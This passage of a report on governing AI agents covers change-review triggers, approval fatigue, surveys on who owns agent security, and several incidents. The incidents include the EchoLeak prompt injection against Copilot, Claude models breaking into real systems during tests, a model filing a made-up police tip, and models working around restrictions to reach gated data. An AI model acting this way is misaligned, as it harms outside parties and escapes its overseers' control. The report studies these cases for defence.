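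Giving an agent more memory can also undo a control. The company's threat model relies on clearing the invoice agent's memory after each invoice. If the developers later let the agent remember each supplier's invoice format to save time, text from one invoice can again affect how the agent handles the next. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) cites research in which agents became less safe after updates to their models, memory, tools or workflows.

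### Which changes should trigger a new review

OpenAI advises companies to record in the threat model what should trigger another review. The triggers listed below would suit the invoice agent. A full review means redoing the threat model for every path the change affects, while a quick check takes about 15 minutes.

| Change | Response | Who is likely to notice first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets a new tool, or a tool gains an operation, input field or destination | Block the new part until a full review | Platform team |
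| Only the wording of a tool's description changes | Quick check for hidden instructions | Platform team |
| The agent gets wider access, or people check its work less often | Full review | Team that runs the connected system |
| New limits raise the possible loss more than 20% above the approved figure | Full review | Payments team |
| The agent gets a new model version or new standing instructions | Rerun the attack tests, with a full review if any result is worse | The agent's developers |
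| Memory lasts longer, or other agents share it | Full review | The agent's developers |
| Another agent starts to rely on the agent's output | Full review of both agents together | Platform team |
| A supplier changes a default setting | Quick check of any control that depends on it | The agent's developers |
| The agent gets a new purpose, new users or a new kind of transaction | Full review with the risk owner | Agent owner |
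| The agent gets a new owner | Quick check, in which the new owner confirms its purpose and access | Identity team |
| An incident occurs, or someone publishes a relevant new attack | Full review of the path involved | Security operations team |
| A year passes without a full review | Full review if the agent can take consequential actions | Security team |

The company can choose a threshold other than 20%, but it should always measure changes from the approved figure. If the €5,000 payment limit rises by 10% a month, no single increase reaches 20%, but after a year the limit is about €15,700. Reducing an agent's access usually requires only a note in the records.

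The wording of a trigger for re-approval greatly affects how much work it creates. Ameur and colleagues counted how often, over 21 months, four rules would have required re-approval of an existing tool.

| When the rule asks for approval | Requests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the tool's definition changes | 2,004 | New behaviour behind an unchanged definition |
| The tool's input fields change | 1,197 | The above, and new wording in descriptions |
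| The new input fields could let the agent do more | 645 | The above, and harmful behaviour released along with a harmless-looking restriction |
| Old requests might stop working | 617 | All 412 updates that kept old requests valid but let the agent send something new |

The third rule is Ameur and colleagues' own. It catches all 412 and requires only 28 more questions than the fourth, the test a software developer would naturally use. But none of the four rules can detect a change in a tool's behaviour if its definition stays the same. A company that runs a tool on its own servers can keep the approved version until someone has examined the next one. It can't do that with a tool on a supplier's server, so it has to limit what data the tool receives.

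A model update needs testing as well as a review of what changed. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, recommends keeping a collection of past failures and rerunning them before any update to the model, instructions, memory or tool rules. The company can also have the new model process copies of real invoices for two weeks, without being able to pay them, and compare its decisions with the old model's. The survey suggests stricter release rules for high-impact tools than for read-only assistants, but notes that strict rules delay useful updates.

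Planned increases in autonomy can follow the same process. OpenAI wants a company to document what could go wrong, what can influence the agent and which actions need approval before it extends the agent's reach. It prefers temporary permissions to permanent ones. For example, if the accounts team needs 40 automatic payments a day at month-end, the payments team can raise the daily limit from 15 to 40 for three days and then let the increase lapse.

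### How many reviewers this takes

Suppose a company has 200 agents, each agent changes twice a month, and every change gets a six-hour review:

200 agents × 2 changes × 6 hours = 2,400 hours a month

If a full-time reviewer works 160 hours a month, the company needs 15 reviewers. Few companies could hire that many, given how scarce the skills are. Now suppose that only 10% of the 400 changes get a full review and the other 360 get 15 minutes each:

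(40 × 6 hours) + (360 × 0.25 hours) = 330 hours a month

That takes about two reviewers. These figures are illustrative, but almost any realistic ones would show a large saving. The saving depends on sorting the changes correctly. If eight of the 400 changes each month are dangerous and six of them are sent to a full review, the other two get only 15 minutes each, which adds up to 24 dangerous changes a year. In that time, a reviewer could notice an optional account number but might not work out that it defeats a control in a different system.

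*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes tools that become malicious through a series of updates, none of which would look suspicious on its own. A reviewer should therefore compare each new version with the one the company approved, rather than with the previous one.

Past changes may be a poor guide to which agents need another full review. In Bharti's test on registry descriptions, rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about a tenth of the servers whose descriptions changed next. About half of those servers were new and had no history, and most of the others had never changed their description before. Bharti recommends checking a description whenever its text changes and rechecking all descriptions periodically. Agents inside a company may follow a different pattern, but new ones will also lack a history.

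The second scheme leaves time for some protection against its mistakes. If 50 of the 200 agents can take consequential actions, a yearly full review of each adds 25 hours a month (50 × 6 / 12). Full reviews of ten randomly chosen minor changes each month add another 60 hours. The monthly total is then 415 hours, or about 2.6 reviewers.

### Checks while the agent is running

Scheduled reviews won't catch every change on the day it happens, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want a central system to check an agent's identity and permissions at every request. In the procurement scenario, this check would have stopped the agent from using any permission the organisation had withdrawn. But it would still have let the attacker approve payments, because the agent's permissions covered them. The organisation would therefore still need to review what the agent should be allowed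 to do.

A person can judge an action that the rules allow but the company wouldn't want. Wang and colleagues studied how people take part in controlling agents by analysing 59 academic papers, 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026.

| Control | Systems that use it (of 21) | Burden on users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent can reach | 16 | Moderate | The limits widen over time |
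| Approval of individual actions | 15 | High | People stop reading the requests |
| Written rules for the agent | 14 | High | Precise rules are hard to write, and the model may ignore plain-language ones |
| Labels that show which data to trust | 0 | High | Few people think about data this way |
| Automatic checks against the user's intent | 0 | None | The checking model can be wrong or manipulated |

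They conclude that no control combines a low burden with strong security. They relied on public documents, so they may have missed controls that companies don't describe. The last zero is also out of date, because Anthropic introduced an automatic check of this general kind in March as a preview for its coding agent, and by August it was the default on most plans (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026).

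Anthropic's users approved 97% of requests, which suggested that they weren't reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

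Anthropic sells the product it tested, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than they might at work and may have been less careful. But other evidence also suggests people approve too much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the action would do. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Perplexity and Anthropic call approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

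Letting users set rules in advance may not help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automatic check, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The group that set rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour than the group that approved each action. Most of its rules (114 of 140) were "ask me", and people then said yes when the agent asked. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. Eighteen actions are too few to show what happens after months of use.

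Despite these results, human approval can still be useful for the invoice agent. A clerk who had to approve 40 payments a day would get 800 requests in a month of 20 working days, and would probably stop reading them. But only about six suppliers a month change banks, which is few enough to telephone each one. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests, so people may pay more attention to a few larger decisions.

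The approver also needs the right information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the facts needed to judge an action may lie outside it. A request to change a supplier's bank account looks normal unless the approver can also see that the agent changed the supplier's phone number a month earlier.

A long record of approvals is weak evidence that an agent should get more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. If a clerk has approved 500 of the agent's payments in a row, the company should check a sample of them before removing the clerk from the process.

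Anthropic's switch to automatic checks could invalidate a threat model. If a company on an affected plan had written in its threat model that a developer approves every command, that statement might have stopped being true in August without anyone at the company changing anything. Administrators can fix the setting in advance, but only if they know that their threat model depends on it.

### Who should keep the review up to date

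The people who run the systems see most of the triggers for a new review. The platform team sees a new field in a tool, the identity team sees a request for wider access, and the security operations team sees the alerts. A reviewer who waits for someone to fill in a form learns of these changes later or not at all. This is a reason to let these teams do the quick checks and block a change until a full review is done.

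But an agent's purpose may change without any technical change. Suppose the purchasing department starts issuing purchase orders for deposits on machines that suppliers haven't built yet. The agent still matches invoices to orders and pays them, with the same tools, model and permissions, so the platform team sees ordinary payments. Yet the company now pays before it receives anything, and could lose the money if a supplier goes bankrupt or never meant to deliver. Someone in accounts or purchasing would recognise the difference at once, and the head of finance would have to decide whether an agent should pay deposits.

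## What surveys find about who owns agent security

No large survey seems to have asked companies who makes an agent's threat model or who approves its launch. The closest surveys asked who controls agents' access, who leads the protection of AI systems, and whether agents have named owners. The share of companies where the security chief is in charge ranges from about one in seven to nearly all, depending on the question.

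### Who controls agents' access

The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026 and published the results in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026). Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance asked which team is primarily responsible for deciding how agents authenticate and access systems and, in a separate question, who is responsible when an agent takes an unintended action.

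| Answer | Decides on agents' access | Responsible after an unintended action |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 28% | 28%, together with IT |
| IT | 19% | Counted with security |
| Development or engineering | 21% | 25% |
| Identity team | 9% | – |
| Business or product owner | – | 18% |
| Several teams together | – | 9% |
| The user who started the agent | – | 6% |
| No clear owner | 9% | – |
| Respondent unsure | – | 15% |

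Security and IT decide on access in 47% of organisations, but only 28% of respondents hold them responsible when an agent does something unintended. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% (47 − 28) said that security or IT decides on access but either held someone else responsible or didn't know who was. This split may be reasonable, for example if the identity team sets up the invoice agent's access and the head of finance answers for its payments.

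The spread of answers shows that companies have made different choices about ownership, and only 9% have no clear owner. Baron (2026), the report's lead author, concludes that ownership is fragmented because no department leads in most organisations, but a company where security decides and one where IT decides both have a clear owner. Help Net Security goes further in the headline of *Who owns AI agent access?*, answering that at most companies nobody knows. The five answers in the first column add up to 86%, so even if the remaining 14% of companies all lacked an owner, the total without one would be 23%.

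The survey is also too small to rank the teams. If the 228 respondents were a random sample, the gap between security (28%) and development (21%) would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so chance could explain it. The 18% of respondents who said their organisation used no agents may also have answered the ownership question, in which case they were describing a plan or guessing.

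### How the question changes the answer

Security teams seem to have a much larger role in a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance ran for Google in summer 2025. They led the protection of AI in 53% of organisations, according to *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025). Decisions about deploying AI were spread more widely, across dedicated AI teams, IT departments and cross-functional groups, as Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence* reports.

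A 2025 survey by Acuvity, an AI security company, suggests a much smaller role for security teams. Security Magazine reports that the chief information officer (CIO), who runs IT, led AI security in 29% of enterprises, while the chief information security officer (CISO) led it in 14.5%. The respondents included business leaders as well as security leaders, according to Proofpoint (2025), which publishes the report.

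Three surveys from 2026 disagree about how often CISOs are responsible for AI governance. Turner, in *Only 6% of CISOs Have Deployed Agentic AI in Security Operations*, reports that nearly all of the 650 CISOs Splunk surveyed said they were now responsible for AI governance and risk management. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports that few of 514 CISOs named themselves when IANS, a security research firm, and the recruiters Artico Search asked which executive had primary accountability for AI governance. Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, describes a survey with Sounil Yu of more than 300 security professionals, and its result fell between the other two.

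| Survey | Respondents | Run or paid for by | What it asked about | Security's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, summer 2025 | 300 IT and security professionals | Google | Which team leads AI protection | 53% |
| Acuvity, 2025 | 275 security and business leaders | Acuvity | Who leads AI security | 14.5% |
| Baron, January 2026 | 228 IT and security professionals | Aembit | Who decides on agents' access | 28% |
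| Splunk, 2026 | 650 CISOs | Splunk, part of Cisco | Whether the CISO is responsible for AI governance | Nearly all |
| Zeltser and Yu, summer 2026 | Over 300 security professionals | The two practitioners | Who is primarily accountable for AI security decisions | Under half |
| IANS and Artico, published October 2026 | 514 CISOs | IANS and Artico | Who has primary accountability for AI governance | 7% to 26%, by company size |

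Many CISOs could truthfully answer yes to Splunk's question and no to IANS's, because several executives can be responsible for AI governance but only one can be primarily accountable. The Google and Acuvity results can also both be right, because a CISO's team may handle protection while the CIO makes the decisions. In another IANS and Artico survey, 64% of CISOs reported to IT leadership.

Larger companies are also less likely to give the CISO primary accountability for AI governance. The CISO has it at 26% of companies with revenues under $1 billion, 11% of those between $1 billion and $10 billion, and 7% of larger ones, though only 73 CISOs came from the largest group, so the 7% represents about five people. Weighted by the number of CISOs in each group, the average is about 18%, and a survey with more small companies would produce a higher average even if no company had changed its arrangements.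 The largest companies most often give the job to a chief AI officer or head of AI (22%).

Between 15% and 19% of CISOs in each size group said that no single executive was accountable. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) reports from the same research that 65% of large organisations have a head of AI security, but creating that role doesn't necessarily make one executive accountable.

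The budget for agent security may belong to yet another executive. In a survey of 285 IT and security professionals that Strata Identity paid for in autumn 2025, 40% said they were increasing identity and security budgets because of agents, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). Another 34% had a dedicated budget line, and 22% were taking money from other security work. These figures don't show who controls the money. A CISO who is responsible for agent security but has to ask the CIO to pay for agent logs has less control than an ownership survey would suggest.

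### Whether every agent has an owner

The most reassuring figure is from Ivanti's *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026), in which 85% of respondents said that every AI agent and workflow had a named, accountable owner. The respondents were 1,500 IT professionals in six countries, rather than company leaders, describing their own IT organisations. Ivanti, which sells IT management software, commissioned the survey in February and March 2026.

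Only 42% of the same group said accountability was clear, so at least 43% (85 − 42) believed that every agent had an owner but still found accountability unclear. For example, the named owner of the invoice agent might not know whether they are allowed to stop it.

A survey for Zenity, which sells security for agents, found almost the opposite. Only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Another 34% put the share between 26% and 50%. The 445 respondents, all IT and security professionals, answered in September and November 2025, and the Cloud Security Alliance published the results in April 2026.

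A few months of progress probably can't explain such a large difference. The surveys covered different sets of agents. Suppose a company's IT department runs 40 agents, all with owners, and other departments run 160, of which 40 have owners. An IT professional could tell Ivanti that every agent in the department has an owner, while a colleague asked about the whole company could say that 80 of 200 do, or 40%. Both answers would be correct, and 120 agents would have no owner.

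The Zenity respondents were also more likely to have shadow agents in mind, since 54% reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents. That range runs from one forgotten experiment to 100 agents that nobody has reviewed. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* gives a higher figure from another 2026 survey. Neither figure can be exact, because respondents were estimating how many agents their company had missed.

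### Who answers and who pays

The SANS Institute surveyed 57 senior security executives and 536 practitioners in 2026. Half of the executives said their organisation had a formal AI risk programme, compared with 36% of practitioners, according to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. SANS calls this the sharpest divergence in its data. Executives may know about policies that never reached their staff. But the two groups may work for different companies, so the comparison doesn't prove that executives and staff disagree about the same programme. With only 57 executives, the margin of error on the 14-point gap is also about 14 points.

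People's jobs also affect which gaps they see. Cisco surveyed 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering for a Splunk report in October 2026. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, reports that 38% had no clearly defined owner for monitoring AI, and that 42% found it hard to monitor mainly because a different team was responsible. The second group described an owner whose information they couldn't get, which is a different problem from having no owner.

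In a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenues above $500 million, 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). Business managers may have been thinking of their own decisions. A manager could give that answer because nobody knows whether the clerk or the agent decided to pay an invoice, even if the company has a clear process for reviewing the agent's security.

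The same respondents can answer similar questions very differently. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, which is the more useful capability when investigating a fraud.

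Most sponsors sell something that would close the gap their survey finds. Aembit, Zenity, Strata and Google each helped write the questions for the survey they paid for, though Cloud Security Alliance analysts interpreted the answers. The sponsors' involvement influences which problems the survey covers and which numbers reach the headlines, but it doesn't make the answers false.

The summary of Aembit's survey says that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. That figure includes everyone who didn't choose "very clearly", so it counts companies that can usually tell the two apart as unable to. The same survey could have supported a more favourable headline, since 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it.

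Zenity's chief executive said that agents routinely exceed their permissions at nine in ten organisations. In the survey, 53% reported that agents had done so, and 8% said that agents never do. The "nine in ten" apparently counts everyone who didn't answer "never", which would include companies where it had happened once.

Repetition can also make one survey look like several. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) quotes a June research note from the Cloud Security Alliance that compiles earlier surveys. The note repeats the 68% figure from Aembit's survey, as well as that survey's findings that 43% of organisations use shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents work under a person's identity. Someone who read both documents might think two groups of companies had given the same answers. Stojan warns that the note combines vendor-sponsored surveys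 that used different methods.

### Missing owners or missing records

The person who owns agent security at a company may not know which agents it has. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents. Of 202 technology and security leaders, 47% lacked a reliable inventory of agents. According to TechInformed, the respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, so they had a use for an inventory.

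Okta asked 306 security executives a similar question for its *Global CISO Insights 2026*. The table compares Okta's result with other results on inventories and tracing.

| What respondents said they could do | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a real-time registry of agents | 21% | Strata, autumn 2025 |
| Reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in every environment | 28% | Strata, autumn 2025 |
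| Prove that an agent caused an incident ("very confident") | 26% | Arkose Labs, 300 leaders, February 2026 |
| Identify all their agents | 47% | Okta, June 2026 |
| See and audit every action an agent takes | 49% | Zorz, October 2026 |
| Easily produce a full record of one agent's last 30 days | About 54% | EMA, published September 2026 |

Roughly half to four fifths of organisations lack these abilities. By comparison, 9% had no clear owner for agents' access, and 15% to 19% of CISOs said no executive was accountable for AI governance. In Zeltser's survey, one in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability for AI security with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't decided who was accountable. The share without clear ownership of monitoring was higher, at 38%, but still lower than most of the figures for missing records.

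Companies therefore probably lack inventories and logs more often than they lack a senior owner for agent security. The comparison is rough because some of these questions set a high standard. A company that updates a spreadsheet of its 12 agents every Friday would not have a real-time registry by Strata's standard, but it might have a reliable inventory by EMA's.

For a single agent, however, the two problems are hard to separate, because a company can't name an owner for an agent it doesn't know about. EMA found that companies had paused or ended 30% of their agent pilots, and that many left the agents' credentials and access in place. Suppose the accounts department abandons a trial of a second invoice agent and the agent's developer moves to another team. The CISO may still be accountable for agent security in general, but nobody is managing that agent's access to the payment system.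 An inventory would reveal the agent, and somebody would then have to decide whether to shut it down.

Enterprises also lack skills and staff. In Okta's survey, the most commonly named barrier to securing AI was poor visibility of AI identities (48%), followed by limited budget and headcount (39%) and separation between AI and security teams (33%). Naming an owner could help with the separation between teams, but it wouldn't add staff.

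Testing is a more direct measure of whether anyone does the security work. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that, of 113 CISOs, 66% had a dedicated AI policy and 71% had not tested their AI systems at all. If both figures cover the same CISOs, at least 37% (66 + 71 − 100) had a policy but had done no testing.

### Whether clear ownership prevents incidents

None of these surveys shows that companies with clear owners have fewer incidents. Google's survey comes closest to supporting governance in general. It found that 46% of organisations with comprehensive AI policies reported early adoption of agents, compared with 25% of those with partial guidelines and 12% of those still developing policies. The Cloud Security Alliance also linked mature governance to staff training and greater confidence.

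Adoption and confidence don't measure safety. A company that adopts more agents has more that can go wrong, and it may have written its policy because it was about to adopt them. Confidence can be misplaced, since most respondents in EMA's survey who felt confident about their agents' access hadn't applied least privilege.

In Zeltser's survey, respondents whose organisations hadn't settled who was accountable were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. Reported controls are better evidence than reported confidence, because a control can stop an attack. But one in eight of about 300 respondents is only about 38 people. The respondents also chose to take part, after an open invitation in Zeltser's *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions* to anyone whose job includes securing AI. And a company that has barely started using AI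 might have neither an owner nor controls, without one causing the other.

Okta reports that half of the companies with "advanced" governance could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes, compared with 26% of all respondents. However, respondents rated their own companies, and Okta defined "advanced" as having automated, real-time access controls. Such controls should make revoking access quick, so the result follows largely from the definition. It is also weak evidence about ownership, since a company could automate its controls without naming an owner for each agent.

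In an IANS survey, CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next 24 months reported clearer governance ownership than pessimistic ones, according to Okoone's *Better AI security today does not guarantee confidence about tomorrow*. They also reported more staff and more authority over budgets, so clearer ownership may not explain their optimism. Optimism had little relationship to how CISOs rated their current risk.

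A survey of this size could easily miss a real effect. Suppose Zeltser had also asked about incidents, and 47% of companies had had one in the past year, as in Zenity's survey. With 38 companies without settled accountability and 262 with it, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 17 percentage points between the two groups. If settled accountability cut the share of companies with an incident from 47% to 37%, the survey probably wouldn't detect it.

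A larger survey could even give the wrong answer, because companies report only the incidents they find. If two companies each have ten incidents a year, the one with a clear owner and good logs might find eight, while the one with neither might find three. The first company would look less secure in the survey, although it is better placed to stop the next incident.

Researchers could avoid this by having the same outside testers attack every company's agents. Before the tests, they would record whether each agent had a named owner, who could stop the agent, and whether the company had an inventory of its agents. They would then measure how many attacks worked and how long each company took to revoke access. Comparing companies with similar inventories and staffing would help separate the effect of ownership from that of better records and more people.

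## Who answers when an agent causes harm?

Unlike surveys, which record what people believe about their own company, incidents show what people did. When an AI system fails, boards want to know who approved it, who was overseeing it and why people missed the warning signs, according to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers. They rarely dwell on the technical cause. It also helps to ask what the agent could access, who could have stopped it and who took responsibility.

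Few companies publish enough detail to answer all of these questions. Three of the four cases below come from detailed reports by people who tested Anthropic's models. These testers knew far more about AI than a typical accounts department, so inexperience probably doesn't explain what went wrong.

### A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal a company's data by sending one email to an employee who used Copilot, even if the employee didn't click on anything. Copilot searches an employee's mail and documents to answer questions. If it came across the attacker's email, hidden instructions in it could make Copilot collect private information. The information could then leave the company in a web address that the employee's browser loaded automatically as an image. The flaw, which the researchers called EchoLeak, put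 any data in Copilot's context at risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft finished its fix in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June.

*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the email got past several of Copilot's defences against this kind of attack, including a classifier that looks for injected instructions and a filter that removes links.

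Each customer had decided to let Copilot read its employees' mail and files. But Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that the exposure came from Microsoft's default configuration, so many customers had probably never decided whether Copilot should read email from strangers. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to act, so there was no known loss to answer for.

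If an attacker had found the flaw in February 2025, a customer's CISO would have had to explain a leak through software that only Microsoft could repair. The customer's reviewers couldn't have inspected the classifier, but they could have noticed that Copilot read strangers' emails, had access to private files and could load content from the web, a combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta. Willison published that name only in June 2025, but Bargury had demonstrated an email attack on Copilot in 2024. A good review could therefore have led the customer to limit what Copilot read, even though it couldn't have found this particular flaw.

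### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can attack computer systems, normally inside a simulated network. In four of these tests, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The same outside partner built all four tests. The models ran without the safeguards that restrict cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products, which is standard for such tests.

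In one case, 15 real systems installed a software package during the roughly one hour it was available. One of them was a security company's malware scanner, and Claude obtained and used that company's credentials. In another case, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company wasn't part of the exercise. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said none of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions before hearing about them.

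Nobody had approved the internet access. The tests relied on telling the model that it had none, which is not a security control. A reviewer could have checked by trying to open a public web page from inside the test environment, which takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of AI. When an outside partner builds the environment, each side can easily assume that the other has done this check.

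The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident, though it had deliberately allowed internet access. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, but no longer is.

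A reviewer who only checked whether someone had authorised the connection would have approved the institute's test. It would have been better to ask what would happen if the model attacked something outside the simulation. The institute could have allowed connections only to a list of approved addresses, but the test would then have shown less about what the model would do with access to the whole internet.

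Outsiders bore some of the harm from that choice, which is a problem for the idea of a risk owner, because an organisation can accept losses for itself but not for others. In the worked threat model, the head of finance could accept the risk that the invoice agent sends suppliers an attacker's message with false bank details. But a supplier that paid a refund into the thief's account would lose its own money without having been consulted. The company should therefore require stronger controls for that threat than its own possible loss would justify.

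### A false tip to the police

Anthropic asked the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a made-up tip through the police department's form. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

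The model's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but didn't rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules for agents, but this case shows that such lists still allow anything their author forgets to ban. Letting the model read live pages but blocking it from sending anything to them would have been more reliable. For tasks that needed a form, Anthropic could have used copies of the pages on its own servers.

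Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police roughly nine days later. The police had been unaware of it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them. Only that filter, which Anthropic didn't control, kept detectives from wasting time on the tip. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

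The tip was one of several incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It notified each US government agency involved and briefed the White House.

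Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic is moving internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure, much as supporters of platform teams recommend. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company had introduced a classifier after the earlier break-ins that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

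| | EchoLeak | Anthropic's security tests | AISI's security test | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent could reach | Employees' mail and files, and the web | The open internet | The open internet | Live web pages and their forms |
| Who had approved that | Customers, often by keeping the default settings | Nobody | AISI | Anthropic, without considering forms |
| Who noticed | Outside researchers | Anthropic | AISI | Anthropic |
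| Who could stop it | Microsoft | Whoever ran the test | AISI | Anthropic |
| What happened afterwards | Microsoft fixed the flaw | Anthropic told those affected and published its findings | AISI published a report and changed its practice | Anthropic told the police and suspended internet access |

In three of these cases, the people at risk learned of the problem from somebody else. A company therefore can't rely on complaints to find out what its agents have done to outsiders. It needs logs that the agent can't alter and someone to read them.

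### What the rules require

Which department made the mistake usually doesn't matter to people outside the company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. Other courts don't have to follow the tribunal's decision, which concerned a chatbot's advice. But a company whose agent renewed a subscription would probably struggle to argue that the agent, and not the company, had renewed it.

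Official rules on AI security mostly divide duties between organisations. The UK government's January 2025 *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* distinguishes three main roles. Developers create or adapt an AI system, system operators deploy it in their own infrastructure, and data custodians control permissions and the integrity of the data it uses. One company can have all three roles. The company with the invoice agent is a system operator, and also a developer if its own staff built the agent. Its database team does much of a data custodian's work.

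The code is clearer than most about threat modelling. Developers and system operators "shall" analyse threats to their systems and address new risks whenever someone adds or changes a setting. If a developer finds a threat it can't resolve, it must tell the system operator, who can then include it in their own threat model. The code is voluntary, so "shall" marks what a company must do to claim that it follows the code. The European standards body ETSI has turned the code into a European Standard, EN 304 223, which divides the roles in the same way and is also voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires it.

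Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, and describes threat modelling as a way to make that assessment more rigorous. It also recommends dividing responsibility among senior decision-makers, product teams, cybersecurity staff and users, which gives more detail about departments than the UK code does. The framework is voluntary too, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

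The EU AI Act is binding, but its most demanding duties apply only to uses it classifies as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life and protect it against attack. The deployer, the organisation using the system, must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, report serious incidents and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't explicitly require deployers to produce a threat model, but they would struggle to oversee a system properly without knowing what could go wrong.

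These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. The delay affects the CV-scoring system in David C's example, but not supplier payments, which are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

| Rules | Status | Who should analyse the threats |
|---|---|---|
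| UK code of practice | Voluntary | Developers and system operators |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Developers and system operators |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | The organisation that deploys the agent |
| Joint guidance of May 2026 | Advice | Suppliers and operators |
| EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk uses | Providers, as part of managing risk |

The joint guidance also advises organisations to define legal accountability for agents in their policies. Even if the company followed everything in the table, it would still have to decide whether the accounts team, the CISO or an architect makes the invoice agent's threat model.

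### Blaming the CISO

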